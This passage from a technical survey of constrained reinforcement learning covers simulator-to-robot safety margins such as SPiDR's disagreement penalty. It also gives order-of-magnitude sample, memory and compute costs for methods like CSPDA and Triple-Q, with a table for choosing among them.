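A uniform margin is also stricter than necessary, because an error in a state does no harm if the policy never goes there. In a simulated run, each visit to a state-action pair with error d(s, a) adds at most γd(s, a)/(1−γ) to the total error. A policy that spends 5% of its discounted time in pairs where d is 0.01, and the rest where the simulator is exact, has a total error of at most 0.045. The learner can add this bound to the cost of each visit. It will then tend to avoid pairs where the simulator is unreliable, and any policy that stays within the limit with the added cost is safe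 in the real environment.

Total variation is a poor measure for robots. If a deterministic simulator places a robot one millimetre from where it really ends up, the two next states are different, so d is 1 and the bound is useless. As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which also measures how far the probability has to move. Their extra cost per visit is

γ × K × distance / (1−γ),

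where K limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the robot's position and other state variables. An error of a millimetre then matters little on open ground and a lot next to a cliff.

### From simulator to robot

Nobody knows the true distance between a simulator and reality in advance, so SPiDR replaces it with a measure of disagreement. It builds on domain randomisation, a common technique in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. At every step of a simulated run, SPiDR does the following:

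1. Copy the current state and action into n other versions of the simulator and record the next state that each one predicts.
2. Compute the variance of the predictions for each coordinate and add these variances up.
3. Multiply the sum by a constant and add the result to the cost.

Any constrained method can then train on the increased cost. Step 1 requires a simulator that can be set to a chosen state, which ordinary policy-gradient agents don't need. In tests on three simulated robots, the extra queries made training only slightly longer for n up to 32, and n = 8 was enough to stay within the limits.

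As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and moved them to two real machines, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but violated it heavily in reality. SPiDR's policies met it on both machines. On the car, they also earned more reward, because the policies trained with plain domain randomisation drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved to the real robot. RAMU, a competing method that also prepares for model errors, followed its commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial.

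The tests were small, with five real trials for each policy on the car and ten on the Go1. A policy that fails one time in ten would still pass ten trials in a row about 35% of the time.

Disagreement is also only a substitute for the true error. If every version of the simulator has the same flaw, they all make the same wrong prediction and the extra cost is close to zero. SPiDR's safety theorem rules this out by assuming that the extra cost is always at least as large as the true error would require, but a user can't check the assumption without real data. A simulated car test gives some reassurance, because SPiDR was the only method compared that met the constraint when the training simulator left out effects present in the test environment.

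As and colleagues suggest combining simulator training with safe exploration on the real system. SBSRL would allow this because its initial estimate can come from a simulator, with B bounding the simulator's error. Real data would gradually narrow the confidence band, whereas a policy trained only in simulation needs its full margin for as long as the robot uses it.

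## One problem costed under each method

The figures in this section are orders of magnitude derived from upper bounds, and they do not predict how long a program would run. They are calculated with every constant and logarithm set to 1, although the constants in the proofs are often in the thousands or millions. A tenfold difference between two methods therefore means little.

The problem has 1,000 states, 10 actions, a discount factor γ = 0.9, a tolerance ε = 1 and a margin ζ = 1. Totals run from 0 to 10, so the tolerance and the margin are each a tenth of the range. The online methods work in episodes of H = 10 steps. Each stored number takes 8 bytes, the computer does a billion basic operations per second, and each simulator query takes a microsecond.

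### With a simulator

The model-based algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues needs 1,000 samples per state-action pair for relaxed feasibility and 100,000 for strict, which makes 10⁷ and 10⁹ in total. The model has at most 10⁷ entries, or 80 megabytes. (In the relaxed case it is usually smaller. Even if all 1,000 next states are equally likely, about 370 of them never turn up in 1,000 draws.)

One planning call with value iteration takes 10⁸ operations. The published loop makes 10⁴ calls in the relaxed case and 10⁶ in the strict one, taking 17 minutes and 28 hours respectively. If the learner stores every policy, the strict mixture takes up 8 gigabytes, a hundred times as much as the model. Bisection reduces the calls to 12 and 21, so planning takes one or two seconds and the mixture has two policies.

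A better planner saves less computation than bisection does. Jin and colleagues list worst-case running times for a known model. Their own algorithm takes about 1.1 × 10⁷ operations here instead of 10⁸. Policy iteration finds the exact optimum, but its worst-case bound is 10¹⁵ operations.

CSPDA, the primal-dual method of Bai and colleagues, needs 10¹⁰ queries for strict feasibility. It stores about 31,000 numbers (250 kilobytes), including the tree that speeds up its updates. The updates take eight minutes at 50 operations per query, and the simulator takes 2.8 hours.

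CSPDA needs just as many queries under relaxed feasibility. Vaswani and colleagues quote a bound for this case that would give 10⁸ queries, but their conversion seems to rescale ε and not the margin.

The solver-based framework of Liu, Yang and Vaswani performs worst of the simulator methods if it uses their mirror-descent solver. That solver's guarantee holds only for errors up to 0.01, so relaxed and strict feasibility both require 10¹¹ samples. The buffer takes up 800 gigabytes. Reading it once in each of 10⁸ rounds takes 10¹⁹ operations, or about 300 years.

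A model-based solver brings the samples back down to 10⁷ and 10⁹, but the version in the paper's appendix adds random numbers of order (1−γ)ε/(SA)⁵ to the rewards. These are about 10⁻²¹ here, too small to change an 8-byte number close to 1, which is precise only to about 10⁻¹⁶. A program would need higher precision or the much larger random numbers that Vaswani and colleagues use.

Variance-reduced value iteration is a better choice of solver when memory is limited, because its guarantee allows errors up to 1. Strict feasibility requires an error of about 0.1, so each call takes 10⁹ fresh queries. With bisection, which the paper doesn't propose, 11 calls are enough, for a total of about 10¹⁰ queries with tables of order 10⁴ numbers. This combination matches CSPDA on samples and memory, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average over training runs.

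### Without a simulator

The online model-based algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang needs 10⁷ episodes for relaxed feasibility and 10⁹ for strict feasibility, if the gap in its proof can be closed. Its ten transition tables have up to 10⁸ entries, which take up 800 megabytes. Planning from scratch before every episode takes 10¹⁹ operations in the relaxed case and 10²³ in the strict case. Replanning only after the model changes, and using bisection, reduces the strict case to about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or six weeks of computing.

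Triple-Q, from Wei and colleagues, stores 300,000 numbers and does a few dozen operations per step. Its theorem applies only after 10²⁵ episodes, or 10³¹ if the constant 16 in the formula is included. At 10²⁵ episodes, the regret formula gives an upper bound of 10 on the average loss per episode, which is the whole range of rewards. The bound falls to 1 only after 10³⁰ episodes. Triple-Q's experiments suggest that these episode counts are so large mainly because the proof is loose, not because the algorithm is slow.

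### A million states

With a million states, the simulator methods need a thousand times as many samples. The relaxed model-based version needs 10¹⁰ samples, which take 2.8 hours of simulator time. The strict version needs 10¹² (12 days), and CSPDA needs 10¹³ (about four months).

Memory use grows faster. At a million states, a dense transition table has 10¹³ entries and takes up 80 terabytes. A computer with 64 gigabytes of memory can hold the table only up to about 28,000 states.

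Sparse storage raises that limit for relaxed feasibility. Suppose each entry uses 4 bytes for the next state and 4 for its count. With 1,000 samples per pair, a pair has at most 1,000 entries, so the model takes at most 80 kilobytes per state, and about 800,000 states fit in memory. A million states would take up to 80 gigabytes, which is slightly too much.

For strict feasibility, sparse storage doesn't help in the worst case, because the learner draws 100,000 samples per state-action pair, enough to fill most of a row of 28,000 possible next states. With a million states, the model could have 10¹² entries, which would take 8 terabytes.

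The model needs much less memory if each action can lead to only a few states. With five possible next states per state-action pair, the model for a million states takes 400 megabytes. CSPDA's tables take about 250 megabytes, so the model-free method saves only about 150 megabytes. With three next states, the model and the tables take almost the same amount of memory. The 64-gigabyte computer has room for up to 800 next states per pair, which would be enough for many robots and board games but not for an environment with noise in every variable.

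The mixture of policies can be too large for memory even when the model fits. The published strict loop would store a million policies with a million entries each, which takes 8 terabytes, while bisection would store two such policies in 16 megabytes.

In the online setting, ten dense tables would take 800 terabytes. For relaxed feasibility, the learner observes only 10¹¹ transitions, so sparse storage cuts this to at most 800 gigabytes. Triple-Q needs 2.4 gigabytes, but the number of episodes it needs grows as (SA)^2.5, from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10³⁷.

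### A smaller margin or a longer horizon

With 1,000 states again, suppose the margin ζ shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The strict model-based version then needs 100 times as many samples, or 10¹¹, but 10,000 times as many planning rounds. In the published algorithm, planning time therefore becomes unmanageable before the number of samples does. With bisection, planning time grows only slightly, because the search needs 28 calls instead of 21, and the number of samples becomes the main constraint. The transition table stays at 10⁷ entries in both cases.

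CSPDA also needs 100 times as many samples, as does its relaxed version. The relaxed model-based version doesn't depend on ζ, so at ζ = 0.1 it needs 10⁷ samples, compared with 10¹² for CSPDA.

The number of episodes Triple-Q needs grows as 1/ζ⁵, to 10³⁵. Its guarantee of zero violation also requires the number of episodes, K, to be at least e^(1/ζ). At ζ = 0.1 this minimum is about 22,000 episodes, too few to matter, but at ζ = 0.01 it is more than 10⁴³ and exceeds the rest of the bound.

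Lengthening the horizon has a larger effect. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while ε and ζ stay at 1, these costs change as follows:

- Relaxed model-based samples rise 1,000-fold, to 10¹⁰.
- Strict model-based samples rise 100,000-fold, to 10¹⁴.
- CSPDA's samples rise a million-fold, to 10¹⁶.
- The published strict planning loop takes 10 million times as long, because it needs a million times as many rounds and each round takes ten times as long.

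Part of this increase comes from requiring more accuracy. Totals now run up to 100, so a tolerance of 1 has gone from 10% of the range to 1%. If ε and ζ both rise to 10, a tenth of the new range, the model-based samples rise only tenfold and the number of planning rounds doesn't change, while CSPDA's samples rise a hundredfold. When tolerances are set as percentages of the range, a long horizon therefore matters much less than the exponents suggest, at least with a stored model.

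A long horizon can also change which planner is best. Jin and colleagues cite interior-point methods, a family of general solvers for linear programs, whose running time depends on the horizon only through logarithms. For 1,000 states, one formula for these methods gives about 4 × 10⁷ operations. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs fewer at γ = 0.9 (1.1 × 10⁷) but more at γ = 0.99 (1.1 × 10⁸). Interior-point methods use at least S² memory, so they would need at least 8 terabytes for a million states.

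### Choosing a method

The table lists the resources each method needs for a problem with 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = ζ = 1. All rows except the first are for strict feasibility or zero violation. Figures in brackets assume bisection and, for the online model-based method, also replanning only after the model changes.

| Method | Access | Guarantee | Samples | Numbers stored | Basic operations |
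|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, relaxed | Simulator | High probability, final mixture, may miss the threshold by 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹² (10⁹) |
| Model-based, strict | Simulator | High probability, final mixture | 10⁹ | 10⁹ (10⁷) | 10¹⁴ (3 × 10⁹) |
| CSPDA | Simulator | Average over training runs, final single policy | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Solver-based, mirror descent with a buffer | Simulator | High probability, final mixture | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁹ |
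| Solver-based, variance reduction with bisection | Simulator | High probability, final mixture | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Online model-based | Online | High probability, final mixture, breaches possible during learning | 10⁹ episodes | 10⁸ | 10²³ (4 × 10¹⁵) |
| Triple-Q | Online | Average and high probability, zero cumulative violation during learning | 10³⁰ episodes | 3 × 10⁵ | 10³² |

**Fast queries.** If the model fits in memory, planning in it with bisection is the best choice. It is faster than CSPDA however long a query takes. The strict version takes about 17 minutes, nearly all of it simulator time. CSPDA would finish sooner than the published planning loop, which takes 28 hours, but only if a query takes less than about 11 microseconds.

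The case for a stored model is even stronger when queries are slow. If a detailed physics simulation takes a millisecond per query, the relaxed version needs 2.8 hours, the strict version 12 days, and CSPDA about four months. The lower bound for strict feasibility means that no other method can achieve it much faster in the worst case. Accepting a small constraint violation, if the application allows it, saves the most time.

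If memory is scarce and each action has only a handful of possible next states, a sparse model is still the best choice. If there are thousands, variance-reduced value iteration with bisection has a stronger guarantee than CSPDA but handles only one constraint. CSPDA handles several and returns a single policy, which the user should test in the simulator before deploying.

Without a simulator, the online model-based method has by far the better sample bound. At 20 decisions per second, its relaxed version would need about two months of experience and its strict version 16 years, even with every constant in the bound set to 1. Triple-Q is worth trying when the model doesn't fit in memory, but with a much smaller safety margin than its theorem requires, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

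Neither online method suits a system where a single unsafe policy does serious harm. DOPE keeps every policy safe if it starts from a known safe one, but with a baseline margin of 1, its formula gives 10¹³ episodes, 10,000 times as many as the strict online method.
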